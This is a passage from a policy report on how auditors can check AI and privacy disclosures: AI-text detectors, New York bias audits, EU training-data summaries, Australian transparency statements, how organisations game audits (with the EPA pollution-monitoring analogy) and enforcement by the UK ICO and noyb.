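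Error rates also differ between kinds of website. Before ChatGPT, the free version flagged about 1% of pages on .com addresses but only 0.2% to 0.4% on .gov addresses, which American government bodies use. In 2026 it flagged about five of 669 .gov pages (0.8%). At the earlier rate, it would have flagged about two by mistake. An auditor could not estimate from so few flagged pages how much government text AI now writes, let alone identify the agencies that had failed to disclose it.

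Even when a detector is right, it cannot show who used AI or how. A reporter may have written an article without help but quoted a statement that someone else produced with a chatbot. Opinion articles in three leading national newspapers were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged as other articles in the same papers. Guest contributors had written many of them, and the newspapers' editors may not have known that AI was used.

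### When undisclosed AI text is lawful

Even if text is correctly flagged as AI-generated, its publisher may not have broken a rule. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, organisations must disclose AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

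Suppose a German newspaper uses AI to write a report on a council meeting, and an editor checks and approves it. The newspaper can publish the report without a label. If it published the same text without review, it would need a label, but a detector would give the text the same score in both cases.

Factual errors might suggest that nobody reviewed a text, but they don't prove it, because editors miss errors too. Russell's team checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and found invented or incorrect claims in 41, compared with five of 100 articles labelled as human-written. An auditor would need drafts, editing records or interviews to show that no review took place.

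The separate duty on providers to mark AI output does not cover standard editing or, as Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) note in *Transparency as Architecture*, AI that leaves the meaning of the original substantially unchanged. A journalist's own article could therefore pass through a grammar tool and lawfully be left unmarked. Schmitt and colleagues add that when people and AI revise a text repeatedly, it may become impossible to separate the human and AI contributions.

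A detector-based audit can estimate how much undisclosed AI text readers encounter, but turning that estimate into a compliance rate also requires evidence about editorial review.

### Missing applicants in New York's bias audits

The bias audits that New York employers post contain figures, which should make them easier to test than general statements about AI. But outsiders can't see the job applications behind the figures, so they can only look for gaps and contradictions in what the employers have published.

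*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, found large gaps in the 116 audits it collected. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several lacked this information for far more applicants than they included. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the number of applicants left out, but not to estimate how including them might change the result.

The missing applicants can hide a disparity. Suppose that an employer's tool selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 90 of 200 women (45%), and another 40 applicants have not stated their sex. Without those 40, the impact ratio for women is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.90.

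If all 40 are women and the tool rejected every one, it selected 90 of 240 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If it selected all 40, the rate for women rises to 54% and the ratio to 1.08. In general, if a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are missing, then:

*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for each group and divided them by the selection rate of the most selected group. They compared the results with the four-fifths rule, a guideline US federal agencies use to look for discrimination. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio below 0.8 and still comply.

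Where audits gave the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case assumes that all the missing applicants belong to the group being examined, which cannot be true of every group at once. When the researchers instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8. Many reassuring ratios are therefore less certain than they look, although this does not show that 28% of the tools' results were discriminatory.

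It is also hard to know whose hiring the figures describe. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may contain little or none of its own data. Gerchick's team found audits from different employers with many identical results. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function. The arithmetic in such an audit can be correct even if the results show nothing about how the tool treats people.

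Software can find some errors without any outside evidence. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the highest rate. In a few tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections beside it. A program could check every posted table for these errors in seconds, but a table that passed could still contain false numbers.

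### Training-data summaries

The EU's training-data summaries are even harder to check, because developers rarely let outsiders inspect the data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found only five documents to assess. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the official template but was not labelled as the required summary.

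The researchers turned the template into 242 questions and gave more weight to the most important ones. One person scored each document and another checked the scores. The questions covered six qualities, including completeness (whether the developer had provided the necessary information) and correctness (whether the information was accurate and reliable).

| Model | Developer | Completeness | Correctness |
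|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 94% | 98% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 89% | 77% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 82% | 89% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 80% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 29% | 27% |

The completeness scores are informative because anyone can see whether a developer has filled in a field. But the researchers treated the template's optional questions as compulsory, to reward developers who gave more detail, so the scores are not legal compliance rates.

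The correctness scores are much easier to misinterpret. Some questions ask whether the listed datasets, dates and amounts of data are accurate, which only someone with access to the training records could answer confidently. Blankvoort and colleagues explain how they read and scored the documents but do not describe comparing them with the data itself. Some correctness marks also depended on how the developer filled in the form. Hugging Face scored 42% for correctness in the section on synthetic data, where it left out one field and put the information in the next.

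A false answer could improve a developer's score. The researchers skipped questions that did not apply, so a developer that reported no web scraping did not have to answer the detailed questions about it. A developer that trained a model on scraped news articles but claimed to have used only licensed data could score 100% on the scraping section, while a competitor that admitted to scraping might lose marks for describing it badly.

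In March 2026, the same researchers wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the four better summaries "clearly meet the AI Act's bar". That is a reasonable judgement about how fully the developers completed the template, but the scores cannot show whether the summaries describe the training data accurately.

Outsiders can occasionally catch a summary that leaves out a source. If Quillon's model reproduced long passages from a newspaper that had never licensed its articles, the newspaper would have good reason to doubt the summary. The newspaper's server logs might also show visits from Quillon's crawler. Neither is conclusive, since the model could have learned the passages from copies on other websites, and a company can collect pages without training on them. A model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on the articles, so outsiders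 can never confirm that a summary is complete.

### How much outsiders can verify

Statements about an organisation's internal use of AI have the least evidence to check them against. If the National Lighthouse Office, the invented Australian agency, had stopped its quarterly tests two years ago, its website would look the same. A freedom of information request might produce the test records, but an auditor would have to make a separate request to each agency and wait for a person to answer it.

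Chatbot notices are at the other extreme, because the notice is itself what the law requires.

| Disclosure | Independent evidence | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice | The chat window | Directly, whether a visitor sees the notice |
| Machine-readable mark | Newly generated output and a working detector | Directly, whether the tested output has a mark |
| Promise to honour a privacy signal | Cookies with the signal on and off | Directly for cookies in the browser, but not for data that companies exchange between their servers |
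| Label on AI-written text | A detector run on many texts | Statistically, roughly how much AI text lacks a label, but not whether a particular publisher broke the law |
| Bias audit | Gaps and contradictions in the published figures | In part, whether the figures are consistent, but not whether they describe the employer's own hiring |
| Training-data summary | Reproduced passages and website logs | Hardly at all, apart from an occasional missing source |
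| Statement about internal AI use | Leaks, interviews and documents released on request | Hardly at all from public web pages |

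## How organisations adapt to what auditors can detect

An organisation that expects an audit can improve whatever the auditor measures without changing how it uses AI. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. The compliance rate for AI disclosures could rise every year without readers learning anything new.

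An organisation could respond to an audit in any of these ways:

- copy the rule's wording into its disclosure
- fix only the item that the auditor tests
- behave differently when the auditor is watching
- write for the program that reads the disclosure instead of for people

### Copying the rule's wording

The DTA required Australian agencies, in their first AI transparency statements, to classify any AI that the public might interact with or be significantly affected by without human review. The Treasury replied that it had no AI that people might "directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention".

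Weatherall and colleagues call this literal compliance and point out that the sentence fits several situations. The public may never interact with the Treasury's AI, the AI may affect people only slightly, or it may affect them a great deal with a member of staff involved at some point. Of the 110 statements the team read, 19 repeated or paraphrased this part of the standard, though those agencies did not necessarily copy their whole statements.

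Weatherall's team blames the standard because it merged separate questions into one. An agency that answered the merged question truthfully had complied. In its current standard, the DTA asks about direct interaction and significant impact separately.

The Treasury has since changed its answer. Its update of 28 February 2026 ruled out direct interaction with the public and decisions made by AI, and said all its AI use had human oversight, according to the revision history in APS AI Tracker's *Treasury*. Weatherall's team had published its criticism 18 days earlier, but the Treasury's annual review was also due on the day of the update, so it is unclear what prompted the change. The new answer is better, though readers still can't tell whether AI significantly affects people by shaping the advice that staff rely on.

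### Measuring shared text

Agencies copy much more than one sentence from each other. Many also adopt the DTA's model statement almost in full, according to Swift (2025), in *APS AI Tracker*. The tracker gives each agency an originality score, which APS AI Tracker's *Reading the data* defines as the share of a statement's text, by length, that appears in neither other agencies' statements nor the model statement. The software ignores links, formatting, punctuation and capitalisation when it looks for matches.

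Suppose the National Lighthouse Office publishes a 600-word statement. The template supplies 90 of those words, and another 150 are a passage that also appears in other agencies' statements. The office could have described its quarterly tests in the space that passage takes up. The remaining 360 words are its own, so it scores 60%.

A low score does not show who copied whom. If another agency copied 180 of the Office's own words, the Office's score would fall to 30% even though its statement had not changed. In June 2026, APS AI Tracker gave the federal health department the lowest score, 0%. The department may have relied on the template, or other health bodies may have reused its text. Pan and colleagues note that several of those bodies use the department's IT systems.

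The tracker had found 175 clusters of shared text by then. In 81 of them, it recorded one agency adding a passage and others adding it later. In another 53, the earliest agency already had the passage when tracking began. In the remaining 41, several agencies shared the earliest date. Even a clear order does not prove copying, because the agencies may have used the same internal draft. The tracker also started nine months after the duty took effect, too late to observe how agencies wrote their first statements.

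A statement can share wording with other agencies' statements and still be informative. On the Australian Bureau of Statistics page, APS AI Tracker marks the heading "Public interaction and impact" as shared with 14 other agencies, but the text below it describes a particular chatbot for the Census Test. An agency could also raise its score by rewording a vague sentence. The tracker's separate measure of similarity in meaning can detect paraphrases, but it also gives high similarity scores to agencies that simply cover the same topics.

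Agencies have good reasons to share text. Many use Microsoft 365 Copilot for similar office work, and a small agency that depends on a larger department's systems may accurately describe them in the department's words. The standard does not forbid shared wording, which can make statements easier to compare. The government also asked for little detail. Lucy Poole, the DTA official in charge of the policy, told Information Age that agencies only had to provide "an overview of their intended AI use".

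An auditor should therefore use the originality score to find statements worth reading, not to decide which agencies have complied. "Staff use Copilot to summarise documents" is informative and "we use AI responsibly" is not, regardless of how many agencies write them.

### Covering a topic without explaining it

To see what agencies wrote about, Pan and colleagues sorted the 2,923 sentences in their 101 statements into ten topics. The table compares their results with the items that the standard required at the time:

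| Topic | Required by the standard? | Statements that covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with policy and law | Yes | 100% |
| Date or frequency of updates | Yes | 98% |
| Contact details | Yes | 94% |
| Monitoring | Yes | 92% |
| Usage patterns | Yes | 91% |
| Usage domains | Yes | 80% |
| Intentions behind using AI | Yes | 79% |
| Impact on the public | Yes | 74% |
| General introduction | No | 58% |
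| Definition of AI | No | 41% |

Every required topic was more common than either optional one, which suggests that agencies used the list of requirements to decide what to cover. That is partly the purpose of such a list. Leaving out a definition of AI was not a breach, but it can mislead readers. The Australian Taxation Office explains that it does not count rules-based analytics as AI. If another agency says it does not use AI but doesn't define the term, readers can't tell whether it excludes the same kind of system.

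Pan's and Weatherall's teams looked for different things, which is why their results on monitoring seem to conflict. Pan's team counted a topic as covered if at least one passage touched on it, and its figure for monitoring was 92%. Weatherall's team found that very few statements set out how agencies monitor or evaluate their AI. The Treasury's statement, for example, mentions "robust processes, regular reviews and audits, and proactive risk management strategies". This would probably count as monitoring under Pan's test, but it does not explain who reviews the systems, how often, or what happens if one fails.

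Pan and colleagues noticed the same weakness in statements about human oversight. Agencies often promised that a person would make the final decision, but generally did not describe how staff reviewed the AI's output or how often they intervened. An auditor who reported that 92% of agencies "explain their monitoring" would therefore overstate how much the public had learned.

### Fixing only the tested item

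Some websites comply only partially with cookie consent rules. In the 2024 crawl by Bouhoula and colleagues, about two-thirds of the sites with a reject button ignored a refusal, so an audit that checked only for the button would have passed them. An audit of recorded consent signals has the same weakness, because a site can record a refusal correctly and still set the cookies the user refused.

The crawl does not show why the sites failed. Some owners may have wanted to look compliant, while others may have bought a banner and never connected it properly to their advertising software. To show that audits caused partial fixes, researchers would have to measure both buttons and cookies before and after site owners learned about an audit.

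Suppose a regulator announces that it will check 1,000 sites, all of which use advertising cookies, for a reject button. Before the announcement, 400 sites have one, and 140 of those honour a refusal. A year later, 800 have one, and 280 of those honour a refusal. The share of sites with a button, which is the regulator's measure, has risen from 40% to 80%, but the share that honour a refusal has risen only from 14% to 28%. The announcement did some good, but much less than the regulator's figure suggests.

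Companies could make similar partial fixes under AI rules. A company could add a notice to the chatbot on its website, which auditors can easily open, but not to its phone app.

### Behaving differently when watched

The strongest evidence that organisations respond to the timing of checks comes from air pollution in the United States, which researchers can measure even when official monitors are off. This evidence applies to AI disclosures only by analogy.

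The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses local monitors to decide whether counties meet national limits on particles in the air. Counties that fail can face stricter controls on factories, and their local governments can lose federal highway money. To save money, the EPA let many monitoring sites run only every sixth day, and it published the dates a year in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The study estimated the particles in the air each day from satellite measurements of their effect on sunlight. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so without the monitoring schedule, particle levels should not have differed regularly between the two kinds of day.

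| Sites or period | How much higher pollution was on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Sites monitored every sixth day | 1.6% |
| The same kind of site, after a month above the annual legal limit | More than 7% |
| Sites monitored every third day | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Sites monitored every day, using the six-day calendar | No detectable difference |
| Sites that later closed, while still operating | About 2.1% |
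| The same sites after closing | No detectable difference |

The last two rows are especially persuasive. The EPA's calendar continued after a site closed, so Zou could compare pollution at the same site on scheduled and unscheduled days, before and after monitoring stopped. Once it stopped, pollution rose on the scheduled days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had temporarily cut pollution on monitored days instead of moving it to other days.

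Local governments seem to have contributed. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which urge residents to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it cannot explain the whole effect. Large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in areas with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can adjust their production.

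A later government study supports the general concern but not the details. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined pollution from 2014 to 2020. It found pollution about 9% higher when sites on a three-day schedule were offline and about 4% higher when daily sites were offline, but its result for sites on a six-day schedule was inconclusive.

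The inspectors found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site, and the EPA replied that its own analyses did not support their findings. Daily sites are also a weaker test of a deliberate response because they do not go offline on a fixed calendar. An event such as a wildfire could both raise pollution and disrupt a monitor. Zou's study is better evidence because it uses a fixed schedule and checks places where nobody had a reason to respond.

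The analogy with pollution monitoring is limited because an agency gains little by removing its transparency statement between audits, whereas a factory can save money by polluting on an unmonitored day. A company might gain more by showing a chatbot notice only to visitors it thought were auditors, if it believed the notice drove customers away. Even then, an auditor who sees a different page from the one ordinary visitors see should first suspect a crawl failure.

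Zou's results also suggest that the incentive matters, since the gap was largest where the risk of breaking the limit was high. Australian agencies face no penalty under the transparency standard, so they have less reason to game an audit than companies that risk large fines under the EU's AI Act.

### Writing for the automated reader

Language models now read disclosures, so an organisation could write one that a model passes but that tells people very little. This is not always easy to distinguish from good practice. For example, headings that use the rule's own terms help software find each item and also help people.

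Studies of AI disclosures have not yet shown that any organisation deliberately tried to fool an audit, for example by writing for an automated reader or changing its behaviour when an auditor visited. The copied sentences in the Australian statements do not show this either. Many agencies had published their statements before Weatherall's team began looking for them in August 2025, and they may simply have been trying to follow the standard.

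This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because researchers have rarely looked. They would need a second measure that organisations were not trying to influence, as Zou had with the satellite. For written disclosures, human readers' judgement could serve as that measure. If language models passed more statements each year but people found the statements no more informative, organisations might be writing for the models.

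### Making an audit harder to game

An auditor who uses a crawler can make unannounced visits on random dates at almost no cost. Many air monitors, by contrast, need a technician to collect a filter, so a predictable schedule saves money. Unannounced visits are most useful for checking chatbot notices and machine-readable marks, which a company could switch on and off around scheduled visits. They do little to improve a vague statement that stays online all year.

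Hiding the schedule also fails if people with an incentive to game it can still see it. The EPA stopped publishing its monitoring calendar in December 2024, after the inspectors raised concerns. State and local agencies still receive the calendar because they run the monitors, yet Zou's evidence on warnings suggests that local governments game the schedule.

Frequent checks may work better than secret ones. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring. In 1993, the EPA estimated that daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Daily crawling is far cheaper, and the APS AI Tracker already does it openly.

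The auditor should also watch for missing data. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a way to test whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect bad air, using the governments' own pollution alerts to identify when they expected it. An AI auditor could similarly check whether a company's chatbot tends to be unavailable during announced audits.

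Another defence is to vary which items auditors examine closely. Suppose an auditor quickly checks all nine items in the Australian standard, then picks three at random to examine in depth. If an agency has written carefully about only three items, the auditor has a 1 in 84 chance of picking exactly those three. The auditor must pick only from what the rule requires, because failing an agency for omitting something it had no duty to publish would be unfair.

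Changing the questions makes results harder to compare over time. The Treasury's old sentence answered the DTA's merged question but does not clearly answer either of the separate questions in the current standard. To measure the trend, an auditor could keep some questions the same every year and rotate the rest.

Human readers can catch literal compliance if they look for something other than what the software checks. A person using the same checklist would probably pass the Treasury's old sentence too. Weatherall's team first planned to check only whether statements met the standard, but found that a statement could meet it and still be uninformative. People can read every Australian agency's statement, since the statements average 554 words and one member of the team read all 110.

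With thousands of organisations, a random sample is more practical. For example, a model might pass 90% of disclosures in one year and 96% in the next. Each year, people read a random 200 of the disclosures that passed and judge whether they explain what the organisation does with AI. If they reject 30 in the first year and 50 in the second, the estimated share of all disclosures that pass both checks falls from about 77% to 72%. With samples of this size, the fall could be due to chance, but a real improvement of six points is unlikely.

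Checks on outcomes are the hardest to game, because an organisation usually has to change its conduct to pass. Examples include counting cookies after a user refuses them and testing newly generated images for a mark. The results still need follow-up. The EPA's inspectors found that pollution was worse on days when the monitors were offline at 151 of 423 sites with intermittent monitoring, but they treated this as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating. The EPA agreed to develop its own screening tool by the end of January 2026. Outsiders have no way to observe an agency's internal use of AI comparable to measuring pollution by satellite.

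Secrecy makes all these defences harder for others to scrutinise. If an auditor hides the tests, an organisation cannot see why it failed or correct an honest mistake, and other researchers cannot repeat the work. Even withholding the list of websites, as the UK's privacy regulator has done, prevents outsiders from checking which organisations an audit covered.

An auditor can largely avoid this problem by publishing the questions and the standard for passing in advance, and keeping only the visit dates and the random sample secret. After the audit, the auditor can release those too, along with the saved pages and the code. Each organisation should have a chance to challenge its result before the auditor names it publicly.

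## What regulators have done with automated audits

When an automated audit flags organisations, the regulator can write to them, investigate them, penalise them or only publish a total. It needs stronger evidence to penalise a company than to write to it, because a mistaken letter takes up a few hours of the company's time, while a mistaken penalty could do far more harm.

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has gone through most of these steps in a campaign on cookie banners. It tested the country's 1,000 most popular websites, and more than half of them failed at first. The ICO resolved nearly all of these cases by sending letters and testing again.

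### The UK cookie campaign

UK law, like the EU's ePrivacy Directive, requires websites to get consent before they store advertising cookies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had checked compliance on a smaller scale before, in an investigation called Operation Cobar. It examined 49 of the country's most visited websites, then checked 34 of them again by hand in spring 2021.

The new campaign began in November 2023, when the ICO wrote to 53 of the top 100 websites. The letters gave them 30 days to correct their banners, according to Paulley (2024), a data protection lawyer. The ICO (2023) gave three reasons for writing to a site:

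- The site placed advertising cookies before the visitor could choose.
- Visitors could not reject these cookies as easily as they could accept them.
- The site placed the cookies even though the visitor had not consented.

The ICO later ran the same three tests on all 1,000 sites. Two of them check what the site does, not only what its banner shows.

The ICO's *Online tracking strategy* reports that 30% of the top 100 sites in its review set advertising cookies without consent or after a refusal. If the 53 letters came from the same review, at least 23 of them concerned only banners that made cookies hard to reject.

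By the end of January 2024, 38 of the 53 sites had changed their banners and four had promised to do so within a month. The ICO (2024) later confirmed that the four had kept their promise. By September, ten of the other 11 had either complied or found an alternative in "consent or pay", where visitors either accept tracking or pay a fee. The ICO had not yet published its guidance on when that model is lawful, so a changed website was not necessarily compliant.

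The ICO's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024) reported that 45 of the 53 sites that had failed in the campaign became compliant, or almost 85%. The form's summary called this a success rate in the compliance of "the UK's most visited websites", but the denominator included only the sites that had failed. If the other 47 sites in the top 100 were all compliant, the rate for the whole group was 92%.

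Expanding the campaign took longer than the ICO had suggested. In January 2024 the ICO (2024) said it was already preparing to write to the next 100 sites, and the 100 after that. By early September it had sent no further letters. In January 2025 the ICO (2025) reported it had assessed 200 sites and raised concerns with 134 organisations, and it extended the campaign to the top 1,000.

The ICO (2025) published the results that December:

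| Result at the most recent test | Websites |
|---|---|
| Passed without any intervention | 415 |
| Failed at first, then passed after the ICO contacted them | 564 |
| Still failing | 21 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Of the 585 sites that failed at first, 96% later passed. The ICO wrote to the operators, opened investigations where letters did not work, and issued preliminary enforcement notices in 17 cases, about 3% of the sites that had failed. A preliminary notice warns an organisation that the regulator intends to order it to comply.

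By April 2026, 992 of the 1,000 sites had passed their most recent test, according to ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2026).

### What the pass rate measures

Because the ICO counts each site by its most recent test, a site that passed in March and went back to its old practices in June still counts as passing until the ICO tests it again. The 99% therefore combines results from different dates and may be higher than the share of sites that complied on any one day.

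Retesting can also inflate the pass rate. If a regulator retests only the sites that failed, it will correct many of its false flags but none of the breaches it missed. Suppose it uses a test with 63% sensitivity, the same as Bouhoula's crawler, on 100 sites that ignore a refusal. It tests each site up to three times and stops when the site passes. If the errors are random, about 75 of the sites will pass without changing anything.

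The ICO has promised to keep testing the whole list periodically, which reduces this problem, but neither set of results included an error rate. It would help to have people retest a random sample of 100 passing sites on the same day.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the letters, because the ICO had no comparison group of failing sites that it left alone. Some of the 415 sites that passed unprompted may have changed their banners because they had heard about the campaign, so counting only the 564 may understate the letters' effect.

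Changes by banner vendors probably also helped. The ICO dealt directly with the companies that supply banners to nearly 80% of the top 500 sites. OneTrust and Usercentrics developed templates for the UK, while Sourcepoint and InMobi improved their existing ones. This is close to what Nouwens and colleagues had suggested. A vendor's new template can also improve smaller websites that no regulator has tested.

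### How far the ICO automated its tests

The ICO did not use software to find the first 53 sites. In response to a freedom of information request, it said it had used no automated tools for the checks. The ICO (2024) told another requester that it had used no scanning software to identify the cookies. It had picked the sites using the research company Ipsos's data on how long people spent on each website in May 2023.

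The head of the ICO, John Edwards, told a conference in 2024 that "our bots are coming for your bots", as Paulley reports, but the ICO was still planning its bots at the time. In January it had announced an AI tool to find non-compliant banners and a hackathon to explore possible designs for it. In an award entry that summer, the ICO described the tools as under development, and in its strategy for 2025 it promised automated monitoring.

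*Mind Your Banners* (Greatrix and Surtee, 2025), a presentation by two ICO officials, listed "testing the UK's top 1000 websites" and a new tool for assessing compliance "at scale" as separate items in the year's plan. The ICO then hired a contractor, Boltive, to scan websites regularly and judge whether their cookies comply. The contract costs £99,680 and runs from 15 November 2025 to 6 November 2026, with an optional six-month extension (ICO, *Online Scanning Services*, 2025). If the scans cover the same 1,000 sites, the price is about £100 a site.

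The contract began less than three weeks before the ICO announced its results, so most of the campaign could not have relied on Boltive's scans under that contract. The ICO may have used another tool earlier in 2025, but it did not describe its testing method in the announcement. The campaign is good evidence that letters, retests and the threat of enforcement can work on 1,000 organisations. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator can rely on automated flags, because people did the checks in the only stage whose method the ICO has explained.

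### The claim that most large sites still break the rules

A few months after the ICO announced its success, ALT Agency, a private firm in Birmingham, reported the opposite. According to Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* (2026), the firm tested 200 household-name websites from 20 sectors. It opened each site in a browser with no stored cookies and recorded what happened before it responded to the cookie banner. Analytics or marketing cookies were already running on 120 of the sites (60%).

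The two results are less contradictory than they look:

| | ICO | ALT Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The 1,000 most popular | 200 household names |
| Cookies | Advertising | Analytics and marketing |
| When it checked | Before a choice and after a refusal | Before a choice |
| Banner design | Whether rejecting was as easy as accepting | Not part of the headline figure |
| Result | 979 passed at their most recent test | 120 set trackers before consent |

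Differences in which cookies the tests counted could explain much of the gap. A site that sets an analytics cookie when a visitor arrives but waits for consent before setting advertising cookies would fail ALT Agency's test and could pass the ICO's. ALT Agency classified 1,731 cookies and found that 670 were for analytics or marketing, but it did not report separate figures for the two kinds.

The law on analytics also changed when revised cookie rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *New exceptions for non-intrusive cookies* (2026). A new exception lets a site collect usage statistics without consent if its only purpose is to improve the service. Greatrix and Surtee explain that a site may count its total visits this way but may not log what each visitor does. Visitors must still be able to opt out, according to GRC Solutions' *ICO cookie compliance crackdown* (2025).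 Some of the analytics cookies that ALT Agency counted may therefore have been lawful, depending on when it ran the tests and what the cookies did.

If all 200 of ALT Agency's sites were on the ICO's list, at most 21 of them could still have been failing in December, so at least 99 of the 120 sites would have passed the ICO's tests. Each of those sites had either set only analytics cookies before consent, relapsed after passing, or been misjudged in one of the two audits. Anyone with both lists and ALT Agency's cookie records could find out which explanation applied to each site.

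The ICO has not released its list of the 1,000 websites. In April 2025 it refused to name them or explain how it had chosen them, although it had revealed the source of the top 100 a year earlier (ICO, 2025). It argued that disclosure could discourage organisations from dealing with it openly and undermine its work while cases were in progress. In October it would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating organisations a requester had named (ICO, 2025). It withheld the list again in March 2026, three months after it announced the results (ICO, 2026).

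These arguments are convincing for the names of sites that failed, since a site may have a good answer to the accusation, but they are weaker for the full list of 1,000 popular websites. Without results, the list would not show which sites had failed, and the ICO had named the 34 sites in its 2021 check. Publishing the list would let others repeat the tests and properly scrutinise ALT Agency's claim.

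### Mass complaints by a campaign group

Organisations without a regulator's powers can also act on the results of automated audits. The Austrian privacy group noyb developed software that scanned more than 3,600 websites in March 2021 for cookie banners that appeared to break the GDPR. The software detected several types of violation, and noyb's legal team reviewed each website.

On 31 May the group sent written warnings and draft complaints to more than 500 companies. Fox Rothschild's *NOYB files 422 GDPR complaints* (2021) reports that companies fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days, but that 82% of them had not fixed all of theirs. A company that corrected two of its five violations would have raised the first figure without lowering the second. A regulator should therefore decide before sending its letters whether success means fewer violations or fully compliant organisations.

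The ICO's first letters got a better response than noyb's, with 38 of 53 sites changing their banners in about ten weeks. The comparison is rough, because noyb examined eight aspects of each banner and the ICO only three. The ICO could also threaten to use its own powers, while noyb could only threaten to complain to a regulator.

noyb then filed 422 complaints with ten data protection authorities. About half went through Austria, which noyb acknowledged would be demanding for an authority with a limited budget and few staff. A later batch of 226 complaints went to 18 authorities, according to Techzine's *EU privacy advocate goes after non-compliant cookie banners on websites*.

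The group had aimed to scan, review, warn and pursue up to 10,000 websites within a year. By October 2022 it had filed a little over 700 complaints. Scanning more websites would have been easy, but a lawyer had to check each additional complaint and an official had to decide it. A regulator that buys scanning software without hiring people to handle the flagged cases will have the same difficulty.

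noyb also reported wider effects. In noyb's *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022), a final scan a year and a half after the first found that more than half of the sites had improved their banners, many without ever hearing from the group. Companies may have reacted to complaints against others, but they may also have been responding to regulators or receiving new templates from their banner vendors. To separate these causes, noyb would have needed similar websites in a country where it had filed no complaints.

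### Human reviews in New York and Australia

Both the ICO and noyb used people to confirm breaches. The reliability of a human check depends on its procedure, as enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 shows. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

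The auditors counted 17 potential problems, not 17 companies, so the figure does not mean that more than half of the employers were in breach. If all 17 were real and included the one that the department had found, the department had detected about 6% of them.

The auditors attributed the poor results to a failure to follow procedures. The department had its own "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office. Software could have made some checks more reliable, such as the search for impossible impact ratios like those Gerchick and colleagues found.

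The department had also relied on complaints to find breaches, with little success. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and written procedures. It will also interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These could show how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score, which Wright and colleagues could not learn from public websites.

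Australia's information commissioner, whose office is the OAIC, took a gentler approach. For the October 2025 review of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, staff mainly read the agencies' freedom of information pages. Holding Redlich's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* (2026) gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

| What the agency published about automated decisions | Agencies |
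|---|---|
| It uses them | 4 (17%) |
| It mentions them but does not confirm using them | 9 (39%) |
| Nothing | 10 (43%) |

All 23 agencies had published the general information that freedom of information law requires, but none had published a policy on automated decisions. An audit that checked only whether the general information was present would have passed every agency.

The ten silent agencies are another case of null compliance, because an agency with the power to automate decisions might not use it. The commissioner did not treat their silence as a breach, but recommended that agencies publish details such as a list of the decisions they automate. The office also plans to revise its freedom of information guidelines.

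The choice of agencies was clever because the laws that allow an agency to automate decisions are public. Once the new privacy-policy duty begins, an auditor could start with these agencies and ask those whose policies don't mention automated decisions whether they use that power. This would not work for private companies, which generally don't need a specific law to let them automate decisions.

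### Enforcing the EU's AI Act

The EU's rules on chatbots and machine-readable marks are too new to have a comparable enforcement record. National authorities have been able to enforce the chatbot notice only since 2 August 2026, and the marking duty for older systems only since 2 December. Four months into its cookie campaign, the ICO had persuaded most of the 53 sites to change but was still dealing with the difficult cases. An authority that began testing chatbots in August and worked at the same speed would not yet have issued a fine, so the number of fines by December is weak evidence of how many companies comply.

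An authority would also have to decide whom to contact. The ICO could write to each website's operator, but a chatbot's provider may be a software vendor. This complicates the case against any one website but can make a campaign more efficient, since one vendor can correct its product for all its customers.

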